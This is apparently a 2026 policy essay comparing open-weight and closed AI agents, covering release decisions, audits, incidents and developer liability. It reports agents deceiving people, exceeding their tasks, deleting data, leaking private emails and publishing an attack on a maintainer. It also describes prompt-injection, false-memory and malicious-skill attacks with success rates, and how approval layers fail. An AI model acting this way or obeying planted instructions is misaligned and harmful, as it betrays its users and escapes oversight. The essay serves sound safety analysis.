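OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. Saachi Jain, who leads safety there, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

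OpenAI had asked what an attacker could make gpt-oss do, whereas the reported problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was what it might do for a customer who meant no harm. OpenAI could hardly have defended the release by saying that other agents also overstep, because every customer who switched to a worse-behaved model would have faced more risk.

OpenAI could also have released the model inside Codex and relied on the sandbox to contain it. It chose not to, even though it could have withdrawn the model later. Shelving a leading model costs money, so the decision is fairly good evidence that OpenAI was concerned about safety. OpenAI may also have worried about its legal position so soon after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

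### Why Amazon, Mistral and Z.AI publish weights

Amazon released Ergo on 1 December 2026 mainly to give customers control. It wrote that customers wanted open weights so that they could run a model on their own hardware or adapt it with their own data. *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that they had also asked for an open-weight model from an American provider.

Amazon also promotes Ergo as fast and cheap. On the company's internal software tasks, Ergo took an average of 14.3 minutes and cost $1.41 per task, while Kimi K3.1 Pro took 21.7 minutes and cost $1.58. Ergo completed 65.4% of those tasks and Kimi completed 58.6%. Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model, completed 85.3%, so customers who choose Ergo give up some capability.

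Amazon can profit from an open model without charging for the weights. It designed Ergo together with Trainium3SR, its own chip system for running models, and rents out computers to people who don't have suitable hardware. A popular open model could bring in more of those customers. Amazon also wrote its own licence for Ergo instead of using a standard open-source licence such as MIT or Apache.

Mistral stresses independence even more strongly. It sells "sovereign AI", which a company or government can own and run itself, and points out that it trained Large 4 from scratch on European infrastructure. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that Mistral is pitching the model to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI. The consulting firm Booz Allen, which tested Large 4, praised the option of keeping data in a particular country when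 required.

Mistral also claims lower running costs. It says Large 4 roughly matched Z.AI's GLM-5.3 on one index of coding agents while using 47% fewer tokens per task. Like Amazon, Mistral can give away weights and still earn money, because it sells access to Large 4 on its own servers. It offered the model there for about three weeks before publishing the weights. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Mistral planned to use that time to test the model with developers, cybersecurity leaders and governments.

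Z.AI, one of China's leading developers, emphasises shared defence. When it announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities found in 269 open-source projects. It wrote that an open world "must also have an open shield" (quoted in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*).

Z.AI trained its new model to find vulnerabilities, then delayed releasing its weights for two weeks because the model had become so good at exploiting them, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as the reason for delaying open weights. Concordia later wrote its risk framework with Z.AI, so it is not a fully independent observer.

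Z.AI's early access for vetted security partners resembled Anthropic's division between Fable and Mythos. However, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that Z.AI's guardrails were temporary, while OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register for their most capable hacking models. Two weeks of early access gives defenders a head start on fixing flaws, but attackers who are willing to wait can still get the capability.

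The framework Z.AI wrote with Concordia gives broader reasons for openness. Researchers can study a model's parameters directly, people can adapt it to languages that large companies neglect, and smaller countries and firms depend less on a few suppliers. These benefits are real, and they also help a company trying to win users from better-known American rivals.

### Do open developers test how agents behave?

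All three developers promote their models for use in agents, but most of the agent tests they highlight measure whether a model can finish a job. Amazon's DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench scores, for example, don't show whether Ergo would stop at a limit the user had set or delete something while working.

Mistral comes closest to testing behaviour. It reports that Large 4 refused 96.6% of harmful hacking requests on average, compared with 87% for GLM-5.3 and 51% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Some of the requests came from AgentHarm, a test of whether agents will carry out malicious tasks. The result is useful for anyone who runs Large 4 as released, but refusal rates don't show how a model behaves after someone retrains it, as Wallace and colleagues pointed out about earlier releases.

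Even an agent that refuses every criminal can misunderstand an honest user. The tests in the table therefore can't replace one another.

| Model | Test | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Ergo | Coding and office tasks | Whether an agent can finish the work |
| GLM-5.3 | The hacking tests CyberGym and ExploitBench | How well it finds and exploits flaws |
| Large 4 | Refusal of harmful hacking requests | Whether the released version obeys a malicious user |
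| gpt-oss | Hostile retraining in biology and hacking | What an attacker could turn it into |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Alignment tests | Whether it deceives people or exceeds its task |

Alignment tests may be the most relevant for someone choosing a model for OpenClaw, because by default the framework won't stop an agent that goes beyond its task. A developer could run these tests on an open-weight model before release as easily as OpenAI ran them on a closed one.

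### Threat profiles and tiered access

Zhang proposes that developers describe the attacker before they test a model. The description would cover six attributes:

- technical skill
- prior knowledge of the field
- organisation
- equipment and facilities
- money
- time available

Without a description of the attacker, two developers can test for "misuse" and reach opposite conclusions because one imagined a teenager and the other a state laboratory. Zhang compares such a description to the plans medical researchers register before a trial, which make it harder to change the question after seeing the results. OpenAI's account of the gpt-oss attacker covered skill, equipment and money, but a full profile would also specify how much time the attacker had and how many people were helping.

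Better threat profiles would make misuse tests easier to compare, but they can't prove a model safe. Zhang quotes the AI researcher David Krueger, who told a Canadian parliamentary committee that current tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Threat profiles also leave out accidents, which have no attacker to describe.

Toh and Jain propose replacing the choice between open and closed with three tiers. Models for learning would have limited abilities and could be open for anyone to download. Models for research and development would be open or gated, with more checks on users as the models became more capable. Only vetted organisations could use the most powerful systems, and nobody could download the weights.

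A system's tier would depend on its capability, its autonomy, its field of use, and its purpose and safety record. If these pointed to different tiers, the highest would apply. On the autonomy scale, a system that only answers prompts scores 0, one that follows a plan with human checkpoints scores 2, and one that acts for long periods with delegated authority scores 3. A score of 3 or more pushes a system towards the top tier even if its abilities alone would not.

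This rule accounts for agents, but it is difficult to apply to weights. The same model might score 0 in a chat window and 3 in OpenClaw, and its developer can't know which people will use. If regulators assumed the most autonomous use, they might have to block the release of many ordinary models, but if they assumed the least autonomous use, the rule would do little about agents. It would be easier to apply to a complete agent product, whose developer knows both the model and its permissions.

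Tse and colleagues propose a simpler scheme. A developer would publish the weights if the remaining risk was broadly acceptable even for altered copies, restrict or stage access if the risk was tolerable only with safeguards, and suspend the release if the model crossed a red line. The developer would also repeat the relevant tests after any important change, including a change in how the model uses tools. A developer could therefore publish an ordinary coding model but would have to retest it before releasing it as an agent.

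### Pressure from the US government

Developers no longer make these decisions alone. In June 2026, an American executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not require licensing. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

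Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the administration's framework as licensing in practice. The Information reported that, as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Without published standards, developers can't easily predict which models the government will object to, and outsiders can't tell whether it treats companies equally.

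In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed requiring developers above certain size thresholds to test their models for catastrophic risks, pay for independent evaluation and publish the results. It also set out options for a government agency to block dangerous models, with safeguards such as requiring the agency to go to court. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict access to models already in use. Such a restriction would work for Claude but not for downloaded weights, so an agency worried about an open model would have to act before its release.

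The June withdrawal gave open developers a selling point. Two days later, The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) advised companies to check whether their most important systems could fall back on an open-weight model they hosted themselves, even a weaker one. It also cautioned that Z.AI had announced GLM-5.2 but not yet published the weights, so customers still depended on a supplier's servers.

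Many American companies had other reasons to use Chinese models, which are cheap and easy to adapt. On 20 November, the Republican chairs of two House committees called this use a security risk in a report that named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor as examples. The chairs warned that removing the models later would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They wanted to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models instead.

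Amazon released Ergo eleven days later. It must have begun work on the model long before the report, but it offered what the chairmen had asked for. Government pressure may therefore force an American company to delay or withdraw a powerful closed model, while one with a somewhat weaker open model can expect political support for publishing it.

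## Have restrictions made closed agents safer in practice?

Restrictions have probably prevented some harm, but there is no good comparison of how often restricted and unrestricted agents go wrong in ordinary use. The evidence comes from experiments, audits and reported incidents. Much of it concerns OpenClaw, because anyone can install it, attack their own copy and publish the results.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

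*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in which twenty AI researchers tried to break six OpenClaw agents. Four of the agents (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and the other two (Doug and Mira) ran on Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.6.

Each agent had its own virtual machine and email account, and received messages on the chat service Discord from its owner, other researchers and sometimes other agents. It could run any command, in some cases with administrator rights, and could rewrite its own instructions. The virtual machines kept the agents away from the researchers' personal files, but nothing else limited their tools.

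In the strangest failure, a researcher who was not Ash's owner emailed it a secret, then asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it suggested resetting the whole account. After the researcher confirmed, Ash wiped its own email set-up. The owner had to reinstall the set-up, and the secret was still in the mailbox on the email provider's website.

Ash had asked for approval, but from the wrong person. A prompt that only the owner could answer would probably have saved the account. Other failures followed a similar pattern:

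- Ash gave a stranger who claimed to be in a hurry a list of 124 emails, and then the text of nine of them.
- Jarvis refused to reveal a Social Security number, but revealed it anyway when the researcher asked for the whole email that contained it.
- An impostor used the owner's display name in a new private chat and got Ash to delete its memory and configuration files. Ash had spotted the same trick in the original channel.
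- A researcher persuaded Ash to follow a "constitution" stored in an online document, then edited the document. Ash removed people from the Discord server and tried to get other agents to shut down.
- An impostor got Ash to email its contacts a made-up accusation against a named person.

Some of the eleven cases were milder. Ash and Flux kept a conversation going for at least nine days, but used only about 60,000 tokens, which would cost little. In another case, two agents helped each other work out how to download a research paper.

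The researchers also describe five attacks that failed. Agents refused to follow instructions hidden in encoded text and images, to forge an email's sender, and to alter stored emails directly. Doug and Mira correctly rejected an email claiming that someone had stolen their owner's accounts, but they checked the claim by messaging the account that had supposedly been stolen.

Requiring the owner's approval could have stopped the deletions, the mass email and the removals from the server. It would have been less practical against the leaks, because an agent that needs approval for every chat reply is of little use. Limiting who could message the agents would have worked better. OpenClaw's documentation warns that everyone who can message an agent shares its powers, so the experiment violated the project's main safety assumption, as plenty of real users probably do too.

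Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen, which takes only one example. They did not try to estimate how often the failures happen, or record every failed attack. They had no comparison group of agents with sandboxes or approval prompts, so the cases can't show how much those safeguards would have helped.

The cases also cannot show that Claude was safer than Kimi. Ash appears in seven of the eleven, but the researchers may have attacked it more. Doug and Mira also ran commands for people who did not own them. Even with almost no limits, the agents seldom started their own projects and usually asked for detailed instructions. Faults in OpenClaw's scheduling at the time may partly explain this.

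### Audits that measured failure rates

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) provide some of the best figures in *Your Agent, Their Asset*. They connected OpenClaw to real Gmail and Stripe accounts and tested twelve kinds of harm, including unauthorised refunds, leaked personal data and deleted files. They ran each test five times with each of four closed models.

The researchers first altered the files OpenClaw keeps between sessions by planting a false memory, changing the agent's instructions or its profile of the owner, or adding a malicious skill. In a later session, they sent a request that triggered the harm. For example, a false memory could make an unauthorised refund look like the owner's normal practice. An attack succeeded only if the agent acted without checking, so a request for confirmation counted as a defence.

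| Attack success rate, by what the researchers planted | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0% | 25.0% | 36.7% | 26.7% |
| A false memory | 44.2% | 80.8% | 83.3% | 89.2% |
| Altered instructions or profile | 33.1% | 63.1% | 75.4% | 85.4% |
| A malicious skill | 55.4% | 57.7% | 71.5% | 88.5% |

The results show that a closed model may do little to protect its user when it runs in an open framework, although newer models have replaced all four models tested and the researchers designed the attacks to work. Malicious skills were especially hard to stop because they can contain programs that run without the model reading them. The best defence in the study, a checklist the agent had to complete before acting, still let through 63.8% of the skill attacks on Sonnet 4.5.

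Accidents matter more to most users. *A Trajectory-Based Safety Audit of Clawdbot (OpenClaw)* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested for some by giving OpenClaw 34 tasks, running on the MiniMax M2.1 model without a sandbox. The agent behaved safely in 58.9% of the tasks, but in none of those with ambiguous instructions, where it always guessed instead of asking. In one of these, a user in a hurry asked it to delete "the large files that are causing lag" from a folder where some large files could be essential.

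Only a few of the 34 tasks, which covered six categories, were ambiguous, so the 0% is a rough figure. An approval prompt listing the files would have given the user a chance to notice the mistake, though this user was about to leave and might not have read it carefully.

Hu and colleagues also explain why a low failure rate may not be low enough. If an agent does something unsafe in a share p of its tasks, its chance of doing so at least once in n independent tasks is:

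1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a failure rate of 5%, an agent that handles 50 tasks has a 92% chance of at least one unsafe action.

The choice of model makes a large difference. In *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026) tested OpenClaw with six models against 47 attacks, then repeated the tests with an added layer that required human approval for actions it flagged as risky.

| Model in OpenClaw | Attacks blocked | Attacks blocked with the approval layer |
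|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.0% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3 Max | 68.1% | 72.3% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 48.9% | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.7% | 31.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.4% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 17.0% | 19.1% |

The approval layer helped every model, but it stopped only one more attack each for DeepSeek and Gemini. It relied largely on recognising known patterns of dangerous commands, so it didn't prompt for approval when attacks looked unfamiliar or came in harmless-looking steps. Shan and colleagues left tests with real human approvers to future work, and tired people would probably do worse.

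An agent isn't necessarily safer because a company hosts it. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary OpenClaw with KimiClaw, Moonshot AI's cloud-hosted version. Both used Kimi K2.5. Attempts to spread from one computer to others on a network succeeded 8.33% of the time in OpenClaw and 66.67% of the time in KimiClaw. These percentages may reflect only twelve tests of each agent, with one success and eight successes, so they are imprecise, but the gap is wide. The researchers attribute it to KimiClaw's more powerful tools and more permissive settings.

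### What happened to OpenClaw's users

Exposed installations are the easiest problem to count. By default, OpenClaw accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, but some owners open its control panel to the internet. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports 21,639 exposed installations on 31 January 2026. The security firm SecurityScorecard found 40,214 by 9 February, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* and SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026).

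Later counts of exposed installations vary widely. According to longform.social, SecurityScorecard's figure later in February was 135,000, and Censys's figure for 31 March was 63,070. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, cites reports of more than 500,000 exposed installations, including more than 15,000 that attackers could take over directly. The counts used different methods, so they don't show a trend.

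Jamieson O'Reilly, a security tester quoted by Krebs on Security (2026), found that a badly configured, exposed panel could give an intruder every password and key the agent used, along with months of private messages. But an exposed panel does not mean that anything was stolen. SecurityScorecard linked 549 of the 40,214 installations it identified, or about 1.4%, to earlier breaches, and such a link does not prove that the intruder came in through OpenClaw.

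Malicious add-ons, which OpenClaw calls skills, are another problem. In early 2026, the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks online attacks, pointed readers to a Koi Security report on 341 malicious OpenClaw skills. That count doesn't show how many people installed them or lost anything.

The evidence on accidents is mostly anecdotal. Summer Yue's agent lost her instruction to wait and began deleting her email. She wrote that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. In another case from February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the charting software Matplotlib, rejected a code contribution from an OpenClaw agent. By his account, the agent then published a blog post attacking him.

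### What happened with closed agents

Customers of closed products have had similar accidents. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that the coding company Replit's agent had deleted his live database, although he had repeatedly told it to change nothing. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating test databases from live ones. In late 2025, a user of Google's Antigravity coding tool reported that it had erased an entire drive after being asked to clear a project's temporary files. The user had turned on a mode that let the tool run commands without asking.

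Attackers can also take over a closed model through a customer's setup. Cline, an AI coding assistant, had an automated process that started a Claude session whenever someone reported a problem on GitHub. On 28 January 2026, an attacker submitted a report whose title contained an instruction to install a package. According to the security firm grith.ai, which Krebs on Security cites, the attacker then used several other weaknesses to get a malicious package into an official Cline update. The update installed OpenClaw, with full access, on thousands of computers without their owners' consent.

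In other cases, the attacker is a customer. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to try to break into about thirty organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. The group had told Claude that the work was legitimate security testing. In February 2026, Amazon described a Russian-speaking attacker with little skill who had used several commercial AI services to break into more than 600 FortiGate security devices in at least 55 countries over five weeks.

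| Incident | Main limit in force | Would an approval prompt have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Yue's inbox (OpenClaw) | An instruction in the conversation | Yes, if the framework had enforced it |
| Exposed installations (OpenClaw) | A safe network default that owners had changed | No, because the fault was in the network settings |
| Malicious skills (OpenClaw) | The owner's judgement | Only partly, because the owner had already chosen to install the skill |
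| Attack on Shambaugh (OpenClaw) | Unclear | Yes, if the owner had read the post first |
| Lemkin's database (Replit) | An instruction in the conversation | Yes, if he had read it |
| Erased drive (Antigravity) | None on commands, because the user had turned off prompts | Probably, if the user had noticed which folder the command named |
| Cline update (Claude) | Too few limits on an automatic process | No, because nobody was there to answer |
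| Break-ins at about thirty organisations (Claude Code) | The model's refusals and Anthropic's monitoring | No, because the attackers would have approved |
| FortiGate break-ins (several AI services) | The services' own safeguards | No, for the same reason |

Yue had nearly the same accident with an open framework as Lemkin had with a closed product. Both had asked their agent to hold back, but the software didn't enforce a limit in either case. The Antigravity user had a closed product, but its prompts were turned off, so it differed little from OpenClaw. In these cases, the settings mattered more than whether the product was open.

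Hosting made more difference in the break-ins. Anthropic noticed the activity on its own servers and banned the accounts, though only after some of the attacks had succeeded. It could not have done either if the group had been running an open-weight model. The most serious known incident, the attack on Hugging Face, came from agents being tested at OpenAI, a closed developer.

### Which models follow planted instructions?

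Laboratory tests can compare open-weight and closed models more fairly because every model faces the same attacks. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that agents using DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those using leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they processed. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that some DeepSeek models had sent phishing emails, run malware and given away users' login details.

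The gap had narrowed by July 2026, when CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* appeared. The testers hid instructions in the emails, calendar entries and documents of a simulated office. They first tried 31 publicly available attacks, and none took over GLM-5.2.

CAISI then used an automated system that kept generating new attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. This second test is probably more realistic, since a determined attacker would also adapt. In an earlier exercise, CAISI found that an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted old attacks well, but new attacks designed for it succeeded much more often. However, the adaptive test of GLM-5.2 covered only one malicious task and one place to hide the attack, so it is weak evidence of how large the gap is in general.

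CAISI tested the closed models with the extra safeguards their developers run for the public, and the open-weight models without any. The comparison fairly reflects what someone gets from an American company and from running a downloaded model at home, but it can't separate the effect of the company's safeguards from the effect of better training. Deployers could also add safeguards to GLM-5.2 or, if careless or malicious, remove those it came with.

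*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports much more data, from a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to take over agents running on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message gave the user no sign of it. In total, 8,648 attempts succeeded, and every model failed at least once.

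Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%. The open-weight models were generally more vulnerable than the Claude and GPT models, with attacks on Kimi K2, for example, succeeding 4.8% of the time. But Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is closed, had the highest rate, 8.5%. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability. Contestants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, so real attackers would probably succeed less often per attempt.

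The contest also suggests that attackers who study a weak open model are poorly prepared to find weaknesses in the strongest closed ones, at least with planted instructions. Attacks that had worked on the open-weight Qwen3 VL never worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and worked only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, though they did much better against weaker models. Attacks that had beaten Opus worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time.

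These tests show that some closed developers train their models to resist planted instructions better, which also helps OpenClaw users who choose those models. None of the tests measured the limits that distinguish Codex or Claude Code from OpenClaw, such as sandboxes and approval prompts.

### What the limits cost

Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026), the two countries' AI safety institutes, point out that an agent may look safe because it fails at its task before getting far enough to leak anything. They recommend measuring safety and ability separately, and checking each step the agent takes as well as its final answer.

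The audit with real Gmail and Stripe accounts shows how much a restriction can reduce an agent's usefulness. Wang, Tu and colleagues told the agents to be cautious about changing their memory and instructions, and to wait for the owner's approval before doing so. The share of malicious changes that got through fell from 87.0% to 5.0%. But the share of legitimate changes that got through, such as noting a shop's refund policy, also fell, from 100% to between 0.5% and 13.2% depending on the model, because the agents could not distinguish them from malicious ones.

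An owner who answered every request could presumably have let the legitimate changes through. But that owner would have had many more prompts to read, and Anthropic's experiment with paid testers suggests that people get worse at refusing dangerous commands as they see more prompts. A limit that stops nearly every action can therefore lead users to approve almost any request.

Hosts can also impose limits unrelated to the user's safety. Quinn, one of the agents in *Agents of Chaos*, used Kimi K2.5 through Moonshot's servers. When a researcher asked about the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai, the reply broke off with "An unknown error occurred", as did the reply to a question about research on censorship in AI models. Someone running the downloaded weights would avoid cutoffs made on Moonshot's servers, but not any refusals trained into the model.

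Companies seldom publish how many tasks their customers abandon because of a restriction. Many Claude Code users turned off its prompts, which suggests that the burden was noticeable. A strict default can therefore leave some people with less protection than a milder one they would have kept.

### Why the incidents are hard to compare

A list of incidents shows what can go wrong but not how often. To estimate the rate, somebody would need to know how many sessions people ran and what share of the incidents became public:

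incidents per session ≈ reported incidents ÷ (share reported × number of sessions)

An open framework can have ten times as many reported deletions as a closed product even if both delete data at the same rate. Suppose the framework has 200 reported deletions in 5 million sessions, and half of its deletions became public. The closed product has 20 in 2.5 million sessions, and only a tenth of its deletions became public. Both then had 80 deletions per million sessions. These numbers are invented because the real ones are missing. Nobody can count OpenClaw's sessions, since the software runs on its users' own machines, and the companies that could count theirs seldom publish the totals alongside the failures.

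Reporting is likely to be uneven too, because researchers can inspect OpenClaw's code and publish what they find, while a company can keep its own incidents private. The number of times OpenAI lost control of agents during testing, for instance, became widely known through California's lawsuit.

The number of security flaws reported depends partly on how hard people look for them. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) found 470 security advisories about OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026, 73 of which came from one coordinated audit. Automated scans can also inflate the numbers. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a scan of OpenClaw that produced 680 warnings. The scanning software classed 615 as probable false alarms, mostly because they concerned access that OpenClaw intentionally gives its add-ons. Of the remaining 65, 31 were confirmed problems.

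People also use the agents differently. Many use Claude Code and Codex for programming, often in folders where they can undo a mistake. OpenClaw's users are more likely to connect it to their email and private messages, where a mistake can be permanent. Even if both kinds of agent made errors equally often, OpenClaw's might do more damage.

Some incidents are also hard to attribute to either closed or open agents. When Claude deletes files through OpenClaw, a closed model makes the mistake and an open framework allows it. In the Cline attack, the attacker used a closed model to help spread an open framework.

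Comparing settings within the same closed product would avoid many of these problems. Anthropic and OpenAI could publish how often sessions with approval prompts, automatic review or no checks ended in an unwanted deletion or message. People who turn off the checks may be more experienced or do riskier work, so a company would get a clearer answer by randomly assigning new users a default setting and comparing the results.

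## Should open developers bear more liability, or closed developers less?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's own systems, and a non-profit and the state of California have sued OpenAI. If somebody had used an altered open-weight model for the same attack, the model's developer could have replied that it no longer controlled the model. The law may therefore give developers an incentive to release open weights, even though they are harder to correct after release.

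### Does the law reward giving up control?

This objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A developer faces less liability if it gives up control of its agent.
2. Developers consider liability when they decide how to release.
3. The deployers who take over control do not bear enough of the losses to take proper care.
4. The law therefore encourages releases that cause more harm.

The law exempts open releases less than the first premise implies. European law will hold commercial developers liable for defects present at release, and American negligence law has no general exemption for free software. But in practice, an injured person has to find out which model was involved. Tse and colleagues point out that a developer cannot trace misuse to its source after publishing a model's weights, which makes the harm harder to remedy. The injured person usually knows even less than the developer.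 A hosted agent, by contrast, leaves records on a company's servers, and a court can order the company to produce them.

Control also helps developers prevent harm, so keeping it does not always cost them more than open release. Suppose a hosted agent injures 100 people a year and its developer has to compensate 60 of them. If the developer releases the same agent openly, it injures 300 people, but only 30 can trace the harm to the developer and win. Open release then halves the developer's compensation bill even though it triples the injuries. But if hosting cut the injuries to 40 and the developer still had to compensate 60% of the people injured, it would pay 24 people, fewer than the 30 under open release.

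There is some evidence that developers respond to liability. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) quotes the law professor Ryan Calo, who thinks negligence law can push AI companies towards stronger testing and controls, as it has in computer security. But a company that publishes its weights to escape liability also gives up income from hosting. It would gain only if:

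liability avoided > income given up

A company that earns billions from hosting its models would not publish them just to avoid $50 million in claims. Amazon and Mistral had more obvious commercial reasons for publishing theirs. Liability is more likely to determine whether a developer publishes its models if it earns little from hosting them. It could also affect smaller choices, such as whether to keep supplying updates.

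*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises deployers to assume that they are liable unless a contract says otherwise. Some have already had to pay, as when a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares (Haykel, 2025, *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*).

Airlines are easy to find and can afford to pay, but many deployers never face a claim. Axios describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another person, who is unlikely to sue over a missed class. Organisations can also be deployers without knowing it. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), most now have staff using agents without approval, often without the directors' knowledge.

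The objection therefore applies mainly to developers that earn little from hosting, and to harm that is too small to sue over or that the deployer cannot pay for. The law probably does encourage these developers to give up control.

Reducing closed developers' liability would weaken this incentive but also give them less reason to be careful. A narrower protection seems better. When a company makes a product safer after an accident, American federal courts do not let the injured person use the change as proof of negligence. Legislators could apply the same idea to monitoring, so that a developer that watches for dangerous behaviour does not face more liability than one that chose not to.

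### The case for light liability on open developers

Someone who maintains a free framework in their spare time has no sales revenue to pay for damages or insurance. If sued, they would probably stop maintaining it, and users would no longer get security fixes.

A developer who gives software away also receives little of the benefit it creates. Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, considers how such "externalized benefits" bear on strict liability for AI developers. Suppose a free tool is worth $10 million a year to its users and causes $1 million of harm to strangers. Under strict liability, a company that sold the tool could pay for the harm out of its revenue, but an author who earned nothing from it would have to withdraw it. The public would then lose a net $9 million a year.

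Open developers also cannot foresee every use, and deployers decide which accounts and machines an agent can reach. The policy writer Dean Ball makes a similar argument for AI developers in general. *Liability for Misuse of Models* quotes Ball's comparison with the phone company, which fraud victims cannot sue just because the fraudster used its lines. Ball proposes a safe harbour that would protect developers from lawsuits when other people misuse their models. Developers would remain liable for their own use of a model, for example if it escaped from an internal system and harmed outsiders. The safe harbour would therefore not have protected OpenAI from a claim by Hugging Face.

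Finally, open tools have public value that a court might overlook when it considers a single injury. Tse and colleagues mention, for example, that people can run open models where the internet is unreliable. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a proposal from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, to give developers of low-risk open models, such as educational tools, broad protection from lawsuits and to give developers of riskier ones less.

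### Unpaid authors and large companies

These arguments apply much better to an unpaid author than to a large company. Amazon and NVIDIA, for example, profit from the models they give away and can afford to pay damages.

OpenClaw falls between a volunteer project and a frontier AI developer. Its foundation has paid staff and corporate donors, so it can take more care than a volunteer can, though a large damages award might still ruin it.

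One option is to hold open-source projects responsible for what they still control, such as add-on marketplaces. Tews and Kolpakov (2026), in *Web 4.0 and the Accountability Vacuum*, report that attackers uploaded more than 1,100 malicious skills to OpenClaw's marketplace within 60 days of its launch. They want such marketplaces to disclose malicious packages, accept audits and face liability if they fail to act.

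Developers can anticipate the common uses of a model without foreseeing every use. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that people allegedly used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes even though the licence banned it. It argues that developers should assess risks by up-to-date standards before releasing a model, instead of relying on the licence.

Courts could apply the same reasoning by asking whether the decision to publish was reasonable, given what the developer knew and had tested. The developer had full control when it made that decision, so it could not escape liability by giving up control later. This seems the best answer to the objection because it removes much of the incentive to give up control without making developers liable for every later misuse.

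Deployers choose what an agent can access, but many accept the default settings. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes a "Reasonable Agent Standard" for developers. It would require an agent to describe an action and get confirmation before doing anything that is irreversible, affects other people, involves significant money or has legal consequences. The paper contrasts this with agents like OpenClaw, where a single permission prompt during setup does little once the agent has begun acting over time. An open framework could meet the standard by default and still let users turn the confirmations off, which would shift more of the responsibility to them.

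### Who would pay under the main proposals?

Negligence law can leave a victim without compensation if everyone took reasonable care. In February 2025, OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission. Haykel notes that OpenAI had built safeguards to prevent this kind of purchase. If the loss had been large enough to sue over, the company could have argued that it had taken reasonable care.

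Under strict liability, that defence would fail. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, whose argument Tech Policy Press summarises, compares frontier AI development to keeping wild animals, whose owners are liable for the harm the animals cause however careful the owners were. On this view, giving up control would do little to reduce a developer's liability, just as an owner who releases a tiger is still responsible for it. But Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Legislators would probably have to introduce it.

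The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a state bill that would make it harder for frontier developers to avoid liability. Developers could not argue in their defense that the model had acted unexpectedly. According to the institute's summary, they also could not use contracts to make others cover their costs, and injured people would have six years from discovering an injury to sue.

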